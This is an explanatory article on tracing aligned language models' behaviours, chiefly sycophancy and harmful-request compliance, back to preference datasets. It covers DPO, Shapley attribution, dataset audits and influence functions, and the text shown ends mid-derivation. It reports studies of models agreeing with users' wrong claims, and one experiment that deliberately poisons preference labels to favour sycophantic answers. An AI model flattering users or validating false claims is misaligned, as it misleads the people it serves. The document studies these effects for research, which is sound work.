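# Tracing an aligned language model's behaviour to the sources of its preference data

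## Preference data, its sources, and what attribution claims

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, part of which uses preference data. This data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, each marked to show which response is better. Training on these pairs can make the assistant more helpful, but it can also make it wordier, more flattering or readier to comply with a dangerous request, sometimes without anyone intending it. Data attribution is the attempt to work out which training data a given behaviour came from. For preference data, that means finding the pairs responsible, or the suppliers of those pairs. Researchers use the results to decide what to keep in a dataset and to explain what caused a fault.

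### How a pair changes a model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, usually from language models, which a person or another model has compared. The response judged better is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses Anthropic's Helpfulness-Harmlessness dataset (Anthropic-HH), in which human annotators made the comparisons. Each label in that dataset is a single binary choice, with no reason given and no measure of how much better the chosen response was.

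Preference training comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The model at the end of that stage is the SFT checkpoint. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the two usual routes from there. The older one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it begins by training a separate reward model to score responses. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, under which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. The reward model's loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

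$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that a reward model with parameters $\phi$ gives to response $y$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability of the recorded preference is one half and the loss on that pair is about 0.69. The loss drops to about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 higher and rises to about 2.13 if it scores 2 lower, in which case training strongly pushes the scores towards the opposite order.

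In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model writes responses (called rollouts), the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the language model from drifting far from the SFT checkpoint. A preference pair therefore affects the language model only indirectly, through a reward model trained on it along with thousands of others.

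Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ again runs over the preference pairs in $\mathcal{D}$.

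$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint, and $\beta$ again sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The formula is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by $s_\theta(x,y)$, which measures how much more likely the response has become since training began.

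This loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so the model learns little about politeness from a polite chosen response if the rejected one is just as polite. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by how wrongly the model currently ranks them. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect, so the effect of any pair depends on what the model has learned from the others.

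OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are recent open model families whose makers publish their training data. Both are trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from automatically checking the model's answers (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*).

### What "source" can mean

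In an invented preference pair, a user writes that a mole on her arm has changed shape and asks whether it can wait until after her holiday. One response, written by a large model, advises her to see a doctor this week. The other, written by a small model, tells her that most moles are harmless and wishes her a good trip. Annotators at a contractor, whose written instructions favour caution on medical questions, mark the cautious response as better. A judge model also scores it higher, so the pair stays in the data. The publisher releases the pair in a dataset called HealthChat, which a developer then mixes with five other datasets.

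This pair can be traced to a constituent dataset, an annotator pool with its instructions, the teacher models that wrote the responses, and a judge. Suppose the developer's model now tells people to see a doctor about a paper cut. HealthChat may contain too many alarming questions. The contractor's instructions may be at fault, the large model may have an overcautious style that the developer's model learned through DPO, or the judge may have discarded every pair in which the relaxed response won. Each explanation calls for a different repair: dropping the dataset, relabelling it under new instructions, regenerating the responses, or changing the judge. Deleting HealthChat and retraining would not show which explanation is right, because the behaviour should improve under all four. To separate them, the developer would need data in which the other sources vary independently of the dataset,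 such as the same responses labelled by a different pool.

Real datasets are just as layered. According to Blank and colleagues, the OLMo 3 preference set contains 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, another 125,000 pairs for which GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers from the responses of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Nobody compared the responses in the Qwen pairs. The label depended only on which model wrote each response (researchers call this delta learning), so the choice of teacher also took the place of a judge. Tülu 3's data do not specify which model wrote each response, which makes it hard to attribute behaviour to a particular teacher. Blank and colleagues could not work out how sycophantic its teachers were on average.

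### The counterfactual behind the claim

An attribution claim compares two models. One trained on everything, and the other went through the same training without the source. For a source $S$ in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(T(\mathcal{D}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[B(T(\mathcal{D}\setminus S))\big]$$

where $T$ is the training process, $B$ a measure of the behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, and $\mathbb{E}$ here an average over the randomness of training and testing. Normally only the model trained on everything exists. The rest of the subject consists largely of ways to find out about the missing one, or to guess.

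The formula leaves some choices implicit. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, distinguish the behaviour, the intervention on the data, and the training process that then produces a new model. They argue that much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from mismatches in these choices rather than from poor approximation. They tested this on a small classifier of clothing images, for which they could compute the relevant quantities accurately. Ranking training examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them more weight. Ranking by a single training step was almost uncorrelated with ranking by a full re-optimisation after a tiny change. A clothing classifier is very different from a language model, but the disagreement persisted even when the quantities were computed accurately,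 so there is no reason to expect better approximation to remove it at scale. Preference data allows even more interventions, because one can delete a pair, swap its label, or replace one of its responses.

An attribution claim also needs to specify the stage of training, since developers may use the same pairs in more than one. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned four models on the chosen responses from Anthropic-HH, then ran preference training on the full pairs. Agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the rise came in the supervised stage. The claim that the preference data caused the bias is therefore true if "without the data" means leaving it out of both stages, but mostly false if it means skipping only preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures how closely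 training examples align with a direction inside the model that is associated with sycophantic answers. Measured through the final model, preference data scored higher than SFT data for OLMo 3 (0.066 against 0.052), the two were level for SmolLM3, and SFT data scored higher for Tülu 3. These scores describe the data and involve no counterfactual model, but they count against assuming that an unwelcome trait must have come from the preference data.

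Attribution claims also differ in whether they concern one particular model or the training procedure that produced it. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, point out that methods based on retraining measure a contribution to the procedure's average result, and cannot distinguish between models trained with different random seeds. That is fine for a decision about a dataset, since the developer is about to train a new model anyway. Retraining gives less direct evidence about which data was responsible for something that one deployed model did.

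### Attribution and valuation, pairs and sources

Attribution estimates how much a preference pair or a source contributed to a particular behaviour, while valuation estimates how much it contributes to a chosen measure of quality, such as accuracy on a benchmark. Both can use the same mathematics and differ only in the function being measured. Papers do not distinguish the terms consistently. Wang and colleagues treat them as synonyms, while *f-INE* (2025) makes a different distinction, using "attribution" for the effect of removing one item from the full set and "valuation" for methods that consider every subset.

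The distinction by purpose matters because the two purposes can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. In experiments by Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, training on the Anthropic-HH dataset improved recognition of immoral actions by 31% on average, but it also raised stereotypical bias by 150% and cut truthfulness by 25%. Someone who valued the dataset by the ethics benchmark alone would want more of it. A pair's value also depends on the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that a pair that helps align one model may harm another. This is consistent with DPO, where a pair's weight depends on the model's current state.

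The answer to an attribution question can also depend on the size of the unit. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists units from a single token up to a whole domain, with single examples by far the most common. A claim that a behaviour comes from a particular source can be sound even when a search for individual pairs responsible for that behaviour finds almost none. Blank and colleagues measured how often OLMo 3 abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, and found that the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Across the 11,000 conversations they tested, the rise amounts to about 2,200 changed answers, or one for roughly every 120 pairs if spread evenly over 260,000 pairs. No single pair need look suspicious or have a measurable effect of its own, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that neither judge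 models nor refined probes of the model's internal activity could find more than a minimal sycophantic signal in the data.

Summing the effects of individual preference pairs also doesn't give the effect of their source. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that ranking examples individually and selecting the top-ranked ones ignores interactions between them. The same problem arises with only two sources.

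### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Suppose that a developer can add two preference datasets, A and B, and has trained a model on every combination.

| Preference data | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| A alone | 7% |
| B alone | 7% |
| A and B | 8% |

Leave-one-out is the simplest score. In the notation of *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), it is $V(D) - V(D\setminus\{i\})$, where $D$ is the set of all sources, $i$ is the source being scored, and $V$ is the measured result of training on the sources in the brackets. Removing A lowers the rate from 8% to 7%, so A scores 1 percentage point. The same calculation gives B 1 point. Together the two datasets raised the rate by 7 points, but their leave-one-out scores add up to only 2.

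The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, averages a source's contribution over every set of other sources that it could join:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of sources, $S$ now runs over the sets that leave out source $i$, including the empty set, $|S|$ is the number of sources in $S$, and the binomial coefficient counts how many sets have that size. Adding the sources in every possible order and averaging what each adds on arrival gives the same values. A raises the rate by 6 percentage points if it comes first (from 1% to 7%) and by 1 if it comes second (from 7% to 8%), for an average of 3.5. B also gets 3.5, and the shares sum to the whole rise of 7, as Shapley values always do.

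The gap between 1 and 3.5 comes from redundancy. The model learns largely the same thing from A and B, and either is enough to teach most of it, so removing one changes little while the other remains. DPO contributes to this because once the model has learned from A's pairs to rank such responses, B's similar pairs get little weight. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove the extreme case for an idealised learner that needs only one example of each kind. Once every kind has a duplicate, leave-one-out is zero for every example, while the Shapley value divides each kind's worth equally among its examples.

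Both scores are valid, but for different questions. Leave-one-out is the right score for a developer who will certainly keep B and is deciding whether to drop A, because dropping A will lower the rate by 1 point, not 3.5. An investigator who used leave-one-out to assign responsibility would almost clear both datasets of a fault they plainly caused. The most useful fact for someone who wants to remove the harm is in the table rather than in either score: dropping both datasets lowers the rate to 1%.

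Shapley shares also depend on how the data is divided into sources. If B's publisher had released it as two files, either of which does everything that B does, A would arrive first in a third of the orders instead of half. Its share would fall from 3.5 to about 2.7, and the two files would together carry about 4.3, although the training data would be the same. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) raises a similar objection about fairness: someone who merely copies a dataset receives half of its value. Similarly, the maker of a harmful dataset could have its share of the blame halved because somebody else had republished it. A just division depends on who made what and when, and $V$ doesn't contain that information.

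The exact formula also takes a lot of computation, because it needs $V$ for every subset of the sources, and each value of $V$ means training and testing a model. Two sources have four subsets, and ten have 1,024. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient data from 22 British health centres, which have over four million subsets. Their general remedy is to add data in randomly sampled orders, stopping once the result has nearly stopped changing. *Local Shapley* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is #P-hard for games in general, which means that no efficient method is known. Sampling is feasible with a small classifier that trains quickly, but much less attractive when each sample is a full run of preference training, which ideally needs repeating with several random seeds.

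Wang and colleagues avoid retraining by computing contributions from gradients during a single run. The version that needs the least compute treats each training step's effect as a sum over its examples, which assumes that no example is redundant. For our A and B, that would assume away the redundancy in dispute.

### Kinds of evidence

Almost nobody trains every model the definition requires, so researchers rely on partial evidence, some of which comes closer than the rest to the full counterfactual comparison.

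Reading the data involves no counterfactual. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju ran a toxicity detector over their pairs and got an average score of 0.13 for chosen responses and 0.18 for rejected ones, so the pairs clearly favour milder language. Yet the toxicity of the trained models hardly changed. Gradient-based methods, of which influence functions are the best known, estimate how a trained model's loss on some test examples would change if one pair were given slightly more weight. This approximates a counterfactual for a very small change, without retraining the model.

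One way to test an attribution method is to plant a cause and check whether the method finds it. Min and colleagues flipped 4.17% of the labels in a set of 15,000 pairs so that they favoured sycophantic responses, then checked whether influence scores identified those pairs. Such tests have a known right answer, which is rare in this field, but natural faults may be less tidy than planted ones. Retraining without the suspected data, or with a different source in its place, comes closest to the definition of attribution because it produces the model that would have existed without that data. Retraining takes so much compute that studies can usually make only a handful of these comparisons.

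Testing selected data also involves training, but its purpose is data valuation. Zhang and colleagues train on the pairs that their scores favour and compare the result with training on the full set. A better result shows that the selection was useful, but not where any particular behaviour came from. For most deployed commercial models, outsiders have only the developers' own reports. A developer has the pairs and the intermediate checkpoints and could run any of these tests, but outsiders cannot repeat them unless it publishes the data.

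## Reading a preference dataset for what it rewards

The easiest evidence to get about a preference dataset comes from its labels. An auditor describes how the two responses in each pair differ, then counts which differences tend to go with the preferred response. The auditor can do this before anyone trains a model on the data. The result describes the labels, for example that annotators usually picked the response with bullet points. It is much harder to infer from this what a model learned.

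### From pairs of responses to named traits

The simplest audits pick a trait in advance, such as length or politeness, and measure how often it wins, so they can find only what somebody thought to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, extract the traits from the data instead. They start from text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that an existing model computes from a text, with similar texts getting similar numbers. For each pair they embed response A and response B and subtract one from the other:

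$$e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$$

They leave out the prompt because including it did not help predict the labels. They guess that a response usually makes clear what the user asked for.

The difference $e_\Delta$ contains information about how the responses differ, but people can't read it directly. To make it readable, Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on each dataset. This small network converts each difference into 32 features, sets all but about four to zero, and is trained to reconstruct the difference from those that remain. Because so few features are active at once, each tends to represent one recurring kind of difference. The features also have a sign. If one represents emoji, a positive value means that A has more emoji, a negative value means that B has more, and zero means that the pair doesn't differ in this respect.

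GPT-5 then reads five pairs with high values on a feature and writes a short description of how the responses in each pair differ. To check the description, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and judges which response in each fits the description better. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values.

The labels come in only at the last step, a separate logistic regression for each feature $j$:

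$$\Pr(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta\big)$$

$z_j$ is the value of the feature, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ are fitted numbers. The word-count term is needed because annotators often favour longer responses. Without it, any trait more common in longer responses would appear to be preferred for itself. Movva and colleagues convert $\beta_j$ into the change in win rate between pairs where A has more of the trait and pairs where B has more, at equal length.

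These features account for a good part of the labels, but how much varies by dataset. They score 0.672 on average at predicting preferences, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A reward model trained on the same data scores 0.766, so the features achieve about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. The share is 93% for Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' responses, but only 30% for Anthropic-HH (also known as HH-RLHF). The listed features therefore miss most of what a reward model can learn from the Anthropic-HH labels.

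Annotators' own explanations give some evidence that the features mean something to them. In part of one dataset, Community Alignment, annotators wrote down why they chose a response, and 60% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. Movva and colleagues also ran a rival method, Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model proposes principles from individual pairs. Across five datasets, 28 of its top 50 principles significantly predicted the labels, compared with 43 of 50 for the sparse features. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed a preference for unsafe responses in Chatbot Arena.

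### What a dataset can measure and what annotators express

Movva and colleagues describe the making of a preference dataset as three draws in a row. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_A$, $y_B$ for the responses, the probability of any labelled pair is

$$\Pr(x)\cdot\Pr(y_A, y_B \mid x)\cdot\Pr(\text{label}\mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

The mix of prompts, the pool of responses, and the annotators' judgement determine what a preference dataset rewards. Its measurable preferences are the traits on which paired responses differ, so they depend only on the prompts and responses. If both responses in every pair are equally blunt, we cannot tell from the labels whether annotators like bluntness. Its expressed preferences are the measurable traits that also predict the label.

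Two of the seven datasets in the study show how much the response pool matters. Annotators for both PRISM and Community Alignment were told to start conversations about values. PRISM takes its responses from 21 models, and its pairs differ mainly in tone and in whether the response engages with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment uses four responses from a single model instructed to express diverse values, and these differ in substance, for example in whether they recommend luxury or budget options. A developer can check how the responses in a pool differ before paying for labels.

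The expressed preferences vary just as much:

| Dataset | Trait of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Anthropic-HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic-HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
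| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit comments, ranked by upvotes | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |

The seventh dataset is the Tülu 3 preference mixture, where the strongest preference is for coherent, fluent language. Each dataset gets its own features, so to compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model look for the same traits in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred in Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in Anthropic-HH. Developers routinely mix such datasets. Movva and colleagues warn that the conflicting preferences could cancel out or have unexpected effects, but they did not test this by training on a mixture.

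The sustainability result shows how easily one can misread such a table. Annotators probably rejected responses that raised sustainability because the users hadn't asked about it. For example, when a user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, the rejected response tells them to rent or buy second-hand for the sake of the planet. Hostility to environmental concerns is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be what caused the annotators' choices, but a model can learn a feature whether or not it was the reason. A reward model trained on these pairs might therefore mark down sustainability even where the user wants to hear about it.

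An average can also hide disagreement within an annotator pool. In Community Alignment, annotators strongly prefer lists to prose overall, but an estimated 18% prefer prose. If the pool had included a larger share of those annotators, the same responses would have produced a different dataset.

### Flipping the votes against refusals

The strongest preference Movva and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena was against refusals. They ranked pairs by the refusal feature, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the highest-ranked pairs, and trained a small reward model on the result. They tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores the right response highest. On the safety questions, where guessing would get 25%, the model trained on the original votes got 8.9% and the one trained with 1,000 votes flipped got 46.2%. Accuracy on everything else, including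 mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

The result is good evidence for a decision about the dataset. A score of 8.9% is so far below guessing that the first reward model must have learned to rank unsafe responses above safe ones, and a small edit to the votes corrected much of this with no measured downside. The result is weaker evidence about which pairs caused the fault. Flipping a vote removes one example and adds its opposite, and a thousand added examples in favour of refusing might have improved the model wherever its fault came from. Attribution requires knowing how the model would have behaved without those pairs, and deleting them would have come closer to testing that. The experiment also tested only the reward model, so it does not show how a language model trained against those scores would behave.

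Relabelling also involves judging which label is right. Some of the refused requests that Movva and colleagues print are plainly objectionable. But one is for a mock interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers, and many developers would want a model to write that.

### Agreement with users who are wrong

Sycophancy is the trait that researchers most often blame on human feedback, but simple counts of agreement overstate it because they include agreement with users who are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) try to separate sycophancy from warranted agreement. They use a language model as a grader, which first gives each of the user's claims one of seven labels, including valid, invalid, contested and unverifiable. It then rates the response's agreeability on a seven-step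 scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6), and flags agreement as inappropriate if the response failed to challenge a claim that called for it.

The researchers checked the grader's flags against human labels twice. Three of the authors labelled 299 responses, and the grader matched their majority on 275. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged a response that the majority did not. The three had discussed their disagreements before settling their labels, so these figures do not measure how often independent readers would agree. On 99 further examples, labelled jointly by five experts, the grader matched 92. Because every error in the first check was a false alarm, the grader's absolute rates of inappropriate agreement are probably too high. Comparisons between chosen and rejected responses should be less affected, as long as the false alarms are spread evenly between them.

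Bhattacharjee and colleagues then graded human preference pairs from three datasets. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column is calculated from the others, excluding ties.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | More agreeable response wins, ties excluded |
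|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The gaps were in the same direction when two other language models did the grading. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to 2.3 points for Anthropic-HH, 2.0 for Chatbot Arena and 0.1 for Community Alignment. The preferred responses were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena and 2.5 in Anthropic-HH. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

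The datasets differ when the user makes an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, with a gap of +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in Anthropic-HH and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters seem to reward validation where it does most harm, while Community Alignment annotators slightly penalise it. The researchers report every subset with more than 100 comparisons, and near that minimum a 23-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points if half the pairs tied. The pattern doesn't hold for invalid claims in general. The gap was −3.5 when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, and +10.1 for invalid factual claims among Community Alignment's American annotators.

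This is evidence against the broad theory that people simply prefer flattery and models learn it from them. The datasets could still teach flattery, though, because training doesn't give the model validity labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset in which many users are right can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a general link between agreement and reward. They did not train a model on the labels, so whether this happens is still an open question.

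### Judge rubrics and user profiles as rival explanations

The same study tests two other possible origins of sycophancy, measuring model behaviour in both cases. The first is the rubric that a judge model follows when it scores responses in training. The researchers started from 3,602 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, and picked 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Claude Opus, whose instructions did not mention sycophancy, wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising the value and one emphasising its opposite. Some of the rubrics were strikingly bad. The one for social harmony, for example, rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

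They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, under each of the 40 rubrics for 1,000 steps. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The trained models answered 3,328 test messages, each containing a questionable claim. The rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% under the emphasising rubrics and 36.93% under their opposites, a gap of 2.95 points that grew steadily from 0.34 at step 10. Training with a neutral judge rubric gave a rate of 37.89%, so about a third of the gap comes from the opposing rubrics lowering the rate.

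All 20 comparisons went the same way, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Since only the rubric differed within each comparison, this is causal evidence that a judge's instructions can make a model more sycophantic. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice. When the researchers drew 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions.

The second candidate is personalisation, where an assistant receives information about the user along with the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 existing models 3,298 test messages written for 953 synthetic personas. When a one-paragraph profile of the matching persona directly preceded the message, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A long technical conversation with no personal content lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so the length of the added text doesn't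 explain the rise. When such a conversation separated the matching profile from the message, the rise was only 2.42 points.

These numbers measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the three origins. The 10.6 points in Anthropic-HH describe which responses people chose, and nobody knows how much sycophancy those choices would produce in a trained model. The other two figures are changes in behaviour, but one comes from a single small model with hand-picked rubrics and the other from larger models with artificially clear profiles.

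Profiles and preference data are also compatible explanations for sycophancy. A profile can bring out sycophancy only in a model that is disposed to respond to it, and the effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Something in how their developers built or trained these models made GPT-4o Mini much more susceptible, and preference data is one possible cause.

### Comparing the labels with a trained reward model

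If biases in preference labels carried over directly into the trained model, an auditor could predict the model's biases from the labels without training it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares a training set with four reward models trained on it, for five traits: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. To make pairs for testing the models, the study had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add a trait, then rewrite that version to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in the trait. People judged 100 such pairs for each trait.

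For structure, labels and models lean the same way. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one response was a list, the label favoured the list 65.5% of the time, and the trained models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of the test pairs. Human judges mostly shared that taste. (The instruction printed for removing structure is word for word the one for removing flattery. That may be a slip in the appendix, but if the researchers really used it, these pairs don't isolate structure.)

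The match is poorer for jargon, which the training labels favoured only 54.4% of the time. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version in 47.5% of test pairs, more than twice the human rate of 20.9%. Vagueness had a correlation with the training labels close to its correlation with people's choices on the test pairs. The labels were therefore little help in predicting that the reward models would pick the vague version about 61% of the time and disagree with the human majority on more than half the pairs. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation with preference on the test pairs was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models.

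Contrary to expectation, the reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. Large general-purpose models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. For this trait at least, the judge models are a bigger concern for developers than these reward models.

Bharadwaj and colleagues take their results to suggest that reward models exaggerate small irregularities in their training data. That is plausible, but all four models were trained on the same dataset. Without a comparison model trained on other data, the preference for vagueness could equally have come from the underlying language models. As a remedy, they added pairs in which the rejected response displayed the unwanted trait. The preference for jargon fell by 26 points and for vagueness by 30, while the change for sycophancy was too small to distinguish from zero.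 These results don't settle where the preferences came from because, as with the flipped votes, such examples can correct a fault whatever its origin.

It is also unclear whose preferences the training labels record. Bharadwaj and colleagues call them human preferences. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which describes the collection of roughly 80,000 pairs, people labelled the 7,221 pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset, but language models produced four of the other constituent datasets entirely. The preference for lists may therefore not come from human annotators.

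### From a lean in the labels to a cause

Suppose an audit finds that a dataset favours flattering responses, and a model trained on it flatters. The dataset may be responsible, but the behaviour may also have come from another dataset in the mixture or have been present already in the SFT checkpoint. The audit alone cannot distinguish these cases because it does not include a comparison with a model trained without the dataset.

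A dataset's lean toward a trait may also have almost no effect on the trained model. The chosen responses in Anthropic-HH use milder language, but this hardly changed the toxicity of models trained on the dataset. Conversely, pairs that look neutral can make a model sycophantic. An audit that finds no lean is therefore only weak evidence that a dataset did not cause a behaviour, particularly for a dataset like Anthropic-HH, where the named traits capture less than a third of what a reward model can learn.

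Comparing two sources raises further problems, because datasets usually differ in all three factors Movva and colleagues set out. The prompts differ, with 37% of the graded conversations in Community Alignment involving users' beliefs about themselves, compared with 10% in Chatbot Arena. An overall gap in agreeability is therefore a difference between averages over different questions. Comparing only invalid moral claims helps, but those claims still come from different people, who vary in how willing they are to hear that they are wrong.

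The agreeability table shows the effect of the response pool. With ties excluded, the more agreeable response wins 59% of the time in both Anthropic-HH and Chatbot Arena. Anthropic-HH has a larger overall gap because in more of its pairs, one response is more agreeable than the other, not because it reflects a stronger preference for agreement. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable response wins only 52% of the time with ties excluded, so ties don't fully explain its small overall gap.

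The remaining factor is the annotation protocol. Chatbot Arena voters compare models for their own purposes, Anthropic-HH crowdworkers choose as if they had written the request themselves, and Community Alignment annotators in five countries take part in a project about values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these roles lead to different judgements. That may well explain part of the contrast between +23.4 and −2.3, but the prompts and responses also differed.

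A cleaner comparison would have Community Alignment's annotators label Chatbot Arena's pairs under their own instructions. If the gap on invalid moral claims disappeared, the likely explanation would be the voters or their role. If it stayed, the likely explanation would be the prompts or responses. Because this comparison would only cover the labels, testing whether the voters made a model more sycophantic would also require training one model on each set of labels and comparing how the two behave.

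## Estimating each pair's influence from gradients

Influence functions start from the trained model rather than the labels, and estimate the effect of giving one preference pair slightly more weight in training. They use gradients, which measure how a loss responds to small changes in each parameter. Because this takes no retraining, researchers can score every pair in a large dataset for any behaviour they can express as a set of examples. The scores rely on several approximations, and how well they match the results of actual retraining varies from closely to poorly.

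### From a small change in weight to a score

Influence functions date from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. Min and colleagues apply them to reward models. Suppose that training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ pairs, where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on pair $i$. Now give pair $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$:

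$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell_j(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. The extra weight pushes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on pair $i$, and they move until the other pairs push back equally hard. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the rate of that movement:

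$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell_i = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The inverse Hessian converts a push on the parameters into a movement, which is smaller in directions where the loss curves more sharply.

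To connect this movement to a behaviour, the researcher supplies a target set, which is a collection of examples that define the behaviour. If $L$ is the total loss on the target set, the chain rule gives the influence score:

$$\mathcal{I}_i = \frac{dL}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla L^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

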